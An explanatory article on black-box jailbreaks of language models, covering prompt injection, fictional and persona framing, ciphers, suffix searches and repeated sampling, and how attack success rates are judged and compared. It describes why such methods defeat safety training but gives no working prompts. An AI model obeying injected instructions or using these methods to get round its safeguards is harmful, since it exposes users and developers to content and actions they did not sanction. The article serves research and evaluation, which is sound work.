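# Black-box jailbreaks of language models by prompt injection, semantic steering and persona prompts

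## What a black-box jailbreak is and what it tries to defeat

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce what it would normally refuse. In a black-box jailbreak, the attacker sends text and reads the reply but sees nothing of the model's inner workings. Anyone with a chat window or a developer account has that much access, and most published methods need no more. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 attacks, only six of which require access to the model's inner workings.

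### From text predictor to guarded assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. Training on a vast amount of internet text adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers, also called weights) until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model is not yet an assistant, and may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

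NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual way of turning a base model into an assistant, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. People write a fairly small set of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model further on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Other people then compare outputs and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that the second model scores its outputs highly.

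Safety training mostly reuses these steps, with examples and comparisons that favor declining or redirecting harmful requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of chemistry or French. The model has no hard-coded rule against producing particular sentences, and any knowledge behind a refused answer generally remains in the model.

A company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. NIST gives the example of a prompt telling the model to be a helpful financial assistant. The system prompt can also include restrictions. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached document as one run of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December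 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers train models to rank instructions above text in the data that merely looks like an instruction, and they label untrusted passages. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it.

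The remaining layer consists of classifier safeguards, which are systems separate from the model. They read the user's input before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as harmful. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five groups by where they act: input filters, the system prompt, fine-tuning of the model, interventions while the model is choosing its tokens, and output filters. Fine-tuning is the most common in the research they reviewed. It adds little computation per answer, but developers have to repeat it for every model. Filters are easier to reuse across models, but each extra check takes computing power and adds delay.

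Not every deployment has every layer, so a prompt that works on the bare model through a developer's interface may fail on the consumer product built from the same model. An attacker often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal.

### The formal definition

Let *M* be a safety-trained model and *P* a request that it would refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to the request and sends the result instead, so that the model returns a response *R*:

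*R* = *M*(*T*(*P*))

In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, the jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(*R*, *P*) = true

where the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the response with the original request and does not see *T*(*P*) at all, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that a match with it would prove nothing.

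A disguised request can get past a model's refusal without producing a real answer. Suppose a restaurant's chat assistant refuses to give away the recipe for the house sauce, so a user asks it for a short story about the kitchen instead, and it writes one in which the cook stirs cinnamon into ketchup. The story is fine as a story but worthless as an answer to the original request, because the model made the recipe up. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) treats this drift as a regular hazard of disguised requests, since the disguise can distort the meaning of the question and the model can hallucinate the answer. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the model neither refuses nor avoids the harmful content, and its answer is relevant to the original intent, detailed and accurate. Other judges check much less, so the attack success rate (the share of requests on which the judge counts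 a success) depends on the judge.

A test needs to establish first that the model refuses *P* when asked plainly, because otherwise *T* has achieved nothing. Xu and colleagues exclude from the definition attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its reply, so that any success reflects the model's own behaviour.

*T* fits multi-turn attacks less well because, as written, it turns one prompt into one prompt, whereas each message in a multi-turn attack depends on the model's last reply. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids this problem by studying only single user messages, because any attack that works under that restriction is also available to an attacker with more freedom. Its single-message success rates are therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve over several messages.

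### How much the attacker can see

The usual contrast to a black-box attack is the suffix search of Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They looked for a string of tokens which, when appended to a harmful request, would make the model open its reply with agreement. Their reasoning was that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on. One can write the aim as a loss, a quantity to make as small as possible:

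*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here *x* is the request, *s* is the suffix and *y* is the agreeable opening, so the loss falls as that opening becomes more probable. The gradient of *L* (its derivatives with respect to the input) indicates which token changes are likely to reduce the loss. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so the search is a white-box attack.

The search produces only text, however, and anyone can paste text into a chat window. In 2023, the suffixes of Zou and colleagues also worked on the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They worked much more often on the GPT-based models, possibly because Vicuna, an open model used to develop the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Researchers call it *transfer* when an attack works on a model other than the one used to develop it. Because of transfer, hiding a model's weights does not fully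 protect it from white-box methods.

An attack can avoid gradients and still need more access than a black-box setting allows. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, and an attacker can use these as a guide. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) presents RAILS, a random search over suffixes that is guided by the model's output scores. Its target is much the same as that of Zou and colleagues, an affirmative opening. The paper calls this setting gray-box, as distinct from white-box and black-box, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) draws the same division.

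| Access | What the attacker can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Text, parameters, gradients, internal states | The suffix search of Zou and colleagues |
| Gray-box | Text and token probabilities | RAILS |
| Black-box | Text only | PAIR, in which one model writes and revises prompts for another |

Gradient-free attacks occupy the lower two rows, but sources draw the categories differently. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses only white-box and black-box, while NIST treats access to token probabilities as a variation within ordinary query access. The same attack can therefore fall into different categories. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* classifies LAA, a search guided by token probabilities, as gray-box, while the table of Xu and colleagues lists it as black-box with the help of a substitute model. *CASCADE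 Against Jailbreaks* uses a stricter definition of black-box, in which the attacker sees only text, and this excludes LAA. The distinction matters in practice because a success rate that depends on token probabilities may not carry over to a service that doesn't return them.

### Three families and their usual names

The restaurant's assistant can illustrate all three families of attack. In *prompt injection*, someone places text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of the developer or the user. A customer review might contain a line telling any assistant that summarises it to add the sauce recipe, and the assistant adds it. *Semantic steering* changes the meaning, setting or order of the request so that the model treats it as acceptable. The user might ask for a scene from a novel set in the kitchen, or approach the recipe through a run of innocent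 questions about ingredients. A *persona prompt* asks the model to answer as an invented character, say the restaurant's retired and talkative founder, or else describes an invented user, such as a new cook on a first shift. (The illustration flatters the attacker. A rule about a sauce would sit in the system prompt, whereas a jailbreak in the full sense has safety training to overcome as well.)

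Only "prompt injection" is a standard term among these labels. "Semantic steering" and "synthetic persona alignment" (another name for using persona prompts) are not, and anyone searching for them would probably miss most of the relevant research. Researchers instead use the terms fictional framing, persuasion and, for attacks that run over several messages, multi-turn or multi-round attacks. NIST gives Crescendo as an example of a multi-turn attack. Researchers commonly call persona prompts role-play, which NIST classifies under "competing objectives", meaning attacks that set a model's trained readiness to follow instructions against its safety goals. Xu and colleagues group framing and persona appeals together as "strategy-based" attacks and put conversations in a separate class.

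Semantic steering, which changes only the words the attacker sends, can be confused with *activation steering*. Activation steering edits a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, while the model is running, so it requires white-box access.

It is also doubtful that personas are a separate kind of attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the ingredients of a jailbreak into core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can be used on their own, and augmentations, which strengthen an attack without carrying the request. It classes a persona set up in the system prompt as an augmentation, along with appeals to false authority and fabricated earlier turns in which the model appears to have already complied. This seems right for the sauce example, where the talkative founder persona reveals nothing until somebody asks about the sauce.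 But most jailbreaks combine several ingredients, so the success rate of a prompt that includes a persona shows little about the persona's effect unless it is compared with the rate for the same prompt without the persona.

The surveys also include jailbreaks outside these three families, such as ciphers, scrambled spelling and translation into less common languages. These methods change the form of a request more than its meaning.

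### Is prompt injection a kind of jailbreak?

Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long objected to its use for jailbreaks. *Prompt injection*, his running collection of posts (Willison, 2025), includes a test he first published in March 2024. Prompt injection requires an application that concatenates a trusted prompt from its developer with text from someone untrusted, while jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into the model. By this test, a person using a model directly, without such an application, can jailbreak it but cannot carry out prompt injection.

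OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, draws the boundary differently and treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third time in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. If OWASP has kept its definition, that ranking covers jailbreaks too. Schulhoff (2024) recounts in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that heATA once held the subset view but abandoned it after a conversation on X.

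NIST has also changed how it classifies jailbreaks. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of its taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The 2025 edition classifies a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's primary user, and reserves "direct prompt injection" for those direct prompting attacks that append instructions to more trusted ones. The separation is incomplete, though, because the same document elsewhere refers to injecting a jailbreak to override the system prompt.

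Much of the disagreement over the term "prompt injection" is about who the attacker is. In one usage, the attacker is the user, who tries to extract something that the developer wants withheld. In the other, a third party attacks the user by writing text that the model will later read. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, used the term in the second sense in October 2025, for instructions that attackers hide in websites and emails. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Approving a CV is not harmful, and no safety-trained model would refuse if the recruiter asked for it. The model's mistake is following an instruction that came from the applicant.

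Willison therefore warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may stop a dangerous question disguised as a family memory but still let through an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Similarly, a model's record of refusing harmful questions in tests is weak evidence about whether it will obey instructions in a stranger's email.

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, but David C doubts that language models will ever allow an equivalent fix, so the name may mislead readers about the remedy.

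The two categories overlap, as Willison concedes. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and email, make the categories even harder to separate because so much of what they read comes from other people. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore assumes that a jailbreaking adversary controls external content as well as user input. An injection is also a jailbreak when it gets the model to produce something its safety training would have led it to refuse. A hidden line that drew out instructions for a weapon would therefore be a jailbreak, unlike the one in the CV.

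## How success is counted, and why reported rates disagree

The judge is only one of several choices behind an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a researcher tests *n* requests and lets the attack draw up to *K* responses to each. Write *qᵢ* for request number *i*, *yᵢₜ* for the response to it on try *t*, and *J* for the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*J*(*qᵢ*, *yᵢₜ*) = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *K*]

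where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The result is a share of requests, not of responses. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 can still have an ASR of 100%, provided that one answer in every hundred passes the judge.

The reported success rate therefore depends on the judge, on *K* (the response budget) and on the model's generation settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) examined all three. It tested eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), whose parameters anyone can download. The test set was 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, so each attack was tested on 150 combinations of request and model.

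### Three judges, three rankings

The simplest of the three judges was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the written criteria of the StrongREJECT benchmark from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

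StrongREJECT is meant to measure how much a response would help the person asking. The judge first decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (*s*) and how convincing (*c*). The score is

*z* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 regardless of its other ratings, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so this response counts, but one rated 3 on both scales does not, because it scores exactly 0.5.

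Their results, added up over the three models, were as follows.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG (the suffix search of Zou and colleagues) | 99 | 32 | 40 |
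| AutoDAN (genetic search over prompts) | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| No attack | 19 | 2 | 12 |

*Successes out of 150.*

Translation into languages with little text online has the highest success rate by keyword matching, at 96%, and the lowest by the StrongREJECT criteria, at under 3%. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final answers and found a cause that explains much of this gap. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had translated the request back into English, probably because it treated translation as the task. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a clumsy restatement of the request. Keyword matching counts that answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't provide the letter.

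The judges differ in more than strictness. The trained classifier counted 94 successes for translation and none for DeepInception, whereas the StrongREJECT judge counted 56 for DeepInception. Keyword matching can also be stricter than the StrongREJECT judge. On Vicuna, it counted 92% of the persuasion cases as successes while the StrongREJECT judge counted all of them, presumably because some answers contained a listed phrase but still helped.

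The study doesn't establish which judge is right, because it has no human reference labels for these responses. Persuasion's first place in the last column is also somewhat suspect, since Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and scored the results. The models are small, two of them date from 2023, and the researchers did not repeat the whole experiment to measure random variation. These limitations don't make the 96% figure credible, but they do mean that the last column can't be taken as the true ranking.

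### Checking judges against people

A 2023 paper reported a 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and included a cut-off answer that seemed to begin instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overrated responses by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so choosing an attack by its keyword score would have been somewhat worse than choosing at random. The StrongREJECT judge overrated responses by only 0.01, and its ranking correlated at 0.85. HarmBench, a classifier trained for this purpose, did about as well. The StrongREJECT results come from its own developers, who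 used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, so they do not validate the Qwen3 version.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides a more independent check of six current judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each part of the answer. It agreed with people on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses, and StrongREJECT came second on both sets. Judges that ask a model for a single overall verdict agreed with people least. One of them, from JailbreakBench, agreed with people on 85.5% of responses in a set without refusals, but only 64.7% of the responses it judged successful were successes by the human labels. Its overall agreement was still high because most of the responses in that set had failed, and every failure a judge recognises counts towards its accuracy.

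*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges much less reliable. People labelled 6,642 responses from attacks on four open-weight models that an automated StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. Their definition of harmful was fairly broad, because a response could count even if its instructions would not work. The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, and found accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing.

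The two results conflict less than they appear to because the judges were tested on different kinds of responses. Mu's first set includes plain refusals, which are easy to classify, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that one judge had already marked as successful, rightly or wrongly. Near-chance accuracy on those responses does not mean that judges guess on ordinary ones. But it does affect the ASR, which depends on responses marked as successful, since the formula counts a request as broken as soon as one response passes.

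Errors of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. If *α* is the true success rate, then the rate a judge reports will on average be

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge passes and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it passes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two models have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures from the first model, but 76% and 16% from the second. Equal accuracy is thus no guarantee of a fair comparison. Nor is the problem hypothetical: developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a characteristic safe answer of Claude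 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

### More tries, more successes

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although the attack is no better. A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would, over 50 independent responses per request, count an attack that never works as succeeding on about 39.5% of requests.

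The success rate over many tries depends as much on how difficulty varies across requests as on the average, so a single-try rate cannot predict it. Suppose 100 requests have an average success probability of 1% per try. If every request has that probability, 90 tries at each will break about 60 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but 90 tries at each will break only one.

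Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread from a modest number of tries. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks as a power of the number of tries. Having measured the ASR at *n* tries, one can project it to *N*:

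ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

Here *a* comes from fitting the curve to the observed successes, and a larger *a* means that the attack breaks the remaining requests faster. If an attack breaks 70% of requests in 100 tries and *a* is 0.3, the projection for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.3, or about 85%. In their tests, projections from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. The simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it treats any request not broken in the first 100 tries as unbreakable.

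Which of two attacks is stronger can also depend on how many tries each is allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less well on the first try than using a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 tries it worked better, and after 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when they changed the test protocol. In the main test, DeepInception had one response per request and scored 32% by the StrongREJECT criteria, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When they gave DeepInception five responses and rewriting one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change in budget does not explain the whole reversal,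 because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points and each revision depends on the one before. Still, the researchers could have reported either attack as clearly superior by choosing the protocol.

### Asking again with no attack at all

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. It can therefore refuse a harmful request on one try and answer an identically worded one on the next.

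Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. With one response per request, the same model had scored 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it scored 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Many of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the true figure at about 42%, without using fixed criteria.

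Even 42% is well above zero. The authors suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without excluding them, which fits the view that refusal is a learned tendency. They leave open how much of the rise comes from the judge's mistakes, and Llama 2 is an old model. A firmer conclusion for testing is that one refusal is weak evidence that the next answer will also be a refusal.

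Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama 2 under 49 configurations of the sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance is more likely to produce a success when many responses are sampled. Researchers who report only the best of many responses could easily mistake the resulting increase for a general weakening of the model's safeguards.

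### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity properly (*measurement validity*). If either condition fails, a larger sample or a significance test will not fix the comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. It reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to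 comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the suffixes it produces as it runs.

Repeatedly sampling responses to the plain request can rival elaborate attacks. On Llama 2-7B, Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% with 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0. In a comparison of 17 attacks using the same requests and a similar budget, the best attack had scored 88% on that model, and many scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature, so the five-point gap means little. Still, if an attack does no better than repeated sampling at the same budget, its results don't show that its wording has any effect.

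A success rate may not be a valid measure of safety failures if the requests themselves are not harmful. The same comparison of 17 attacks included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a provider's policy does not forbid on any sensible reading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the comparison's ten "political activities" requests against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. The reported success rate of over 80% in this category is therefore poor evidence of a safety failure.

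### Is the jailbroken answer any good?

Even a careful judge may lack the expertise to tell whether a technical answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid the difficulty by using questions with known answers. They took models that could already solve mathematics problems and answer biology questions, then made them refuse those subjects, either through the system prompt or through further training. After jailbreaking the models, they compared the accuracy of the answers with the accuracy of the originals. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of accuracy lost:

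tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered count towards the second term, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by as much as 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved about 94% of school-level mathematics problems, and PAIR's 91% relative reduction would leave it solving about 8%. Simply overriding the system prompt restored full accuracy, so the artificial refusals did not cause the loss. The researchers also disguised mathematics problems as harmful requests, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its ordinary safety training. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

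They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum reasoning effort. The largest losses came from ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Jailbreaks based on role-play or prompt injection lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but lowered that of the more capable models by only single-digit percentages.

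The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different attacks, and PAIR's repeated rewriting may alter a question more than a fixed template does. For current models, though, the later result should carry more weight. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers. Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on longer tasks. The loss was larger on questions that demanded more reasoning, and a preliminary test on a task carried out with tools found an average loss of 40%.

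### What to ask of a reported rate

The first things to check about a reported success rate are what the judge counted as success and whether anyone compared its verdicts with human labels for the same attack and model. That check should cover the whole procedure, including how the researchers chose one response from many, because a judge that is reliable on single responses may not be reliable on the best of a hundred. It also matters whether the judge's scores helped steer the attack, since a search can find responses that score well but contain nothing useful.

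The budget should include every try and every setting, not only those that appear in the headline. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on a small open model, Mistral-7B, in nine configurations. The best one succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, yet at least one configuration worked on 88%. The headline figure of 69% would thus overstate what a typical configuration achieves and understate what a persistent attacker could. (The 88% needs a little caution of its own, as nine configurations also give the judge nine chances to be wrong.)

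The gain from an attack is its score minus the score of the plain request, measured at the same budget and sampling settings. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, placing examples of compliance before the request scored 44% on Vicuna by the StrongREJECT criteria, while the plain request scored 24%. The attack therefore added 20 percentage points, less than half of the headline rate.

Finally, the number and nature of the requests affect how far reported rates can be compared. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence in the worst case. By the same calculation, 50 requests leave a margin of about 12 points, which is larger than many of the differences that papers report between attacks. An ASR also counts a rude letter the same as weapon instructions, unless the researchers rate severity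 separately.

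## Theoretical arguments for why wording can defeat safety training

A model that had learned exactly which outputs to withhold would refuse both a disguised request and its plain version, because both are requests for the same thing. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why real models don't, and researchers still use its terms for them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

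Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. *Competing objectives* arise when a prompt makes these goals conflict. A user might make a harmful request and tell the model to open its answer enthusiastically. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. Refusals rarely follow enthusiastic openings in ordinary text, so the model's training to predict text then favours answering the request.

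Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of such instructions mattered, using GPT-4 and 32 harmful requests. Asking for an agreeable opening worked on seven requests (22%), and asking for a neutral greeting worked on two (6%). Rules against the usual language of refusal worked on eight (25%), while the same rules reversed worked on none. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the simpler idea that any extra text distracts the model.

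*Mismatched generalisation* occurs when a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training did not cover. This can happen because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues sent requests in an encoding that computers use to transmit data as text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The more capable model was easier to attack this way, but a popular persona prompt worked more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% of requests) than on GPT-4 (75%).

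In this account, persona prompts work mainly through competing objectives, because they surround the request with detailed instructions for playing a character. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) instead classifies impersonation separately from attacks that exploit conflicts between norms. Ciphers and translation belong under mismatched generalisation. Semantic steering can fall under either category. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives, while Wei and colleagues treat a request for an article in the style of a particular website as mismatched generalisation. Prompt injection fits the account least well. An instruction hidden in a document exploits the model's training to follow instructions, but in the case of the job applicant's CV, no safety goal conflicts with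 the instruction. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data explains that case better.

Almost any successful jailbreak can be made to fit the scheme afterwards, which limits how much the scheme explains. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm it only indirectly, because the models were proprietary. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. The scheme does lead to one useful prediction, that training against known attacks will not be enough. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the 2023 tests, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

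Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximises

average reward − *λ* × (distance from the original model)

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. The penalty keeps the model fluent and useful, but it also holds the model close to a text predictor that would have answered. A larger model trained on this objective faces the same trade-off, and it understands more kinds of input that the safety examples would have to cover. The success rates above come from models of early 2023 and indicate little about current ones. The argument about the objective applies wherever developers still train in this way.

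### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a related idea precise enough to prove a theorem. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a weighted sum:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

*P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The training text came from many sources, some polite and some abusive, so one can picture the components as different kinds of author. Safety training makes *α* small.

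A prompt then acts as evidence about which author is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt *s* are

*α* / (1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)

Suppose *α* is 0.001, so the odds in favor of the bad component start at 1 to 999, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds. After ten sentences they are 2¹⁰ to 999, or 1,024 to 999, which is about even.

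| Sentences in the prompt | Odds for the bad component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

If safety training cut *α* by another factor of a thousand, to one in a million, the odds would still become even, but at the twentieth sentence instead of the tenth.

The theorem generalises this arithmetic. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from *P*₋ raises the logarithm of *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) by more than *β* on average. For any small *ε*, there is then a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below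 *γ* + *ε*, with a length in sentences of

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

In the example, *β* is log 2, or about 0.69, so with *ε* = 0.1 the formula gives a little over 15 sentences. This is an upper limit, so shorter prompts may work.

Some ordinary defences mean an attacker needs a longer prompt, but they don't prevent the attack. With a protective system prompt, the length that the theorem guarantees will be enough grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become evidence for the good component, so an attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Generating *n* answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds just (log *n*)/*β* sentences to the attacker's prompt, or about ten in the example for a thousand answers.

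The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, though it is often summarised as the claim that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. If a model misbehaved at random in one sentence out of every thousand, regardless of what came before, no prompt could raise that probability. The mixture assumption rules out such a model. On this account, real models are vulnerable because they are sensitive to context, which is also what makes them useful.

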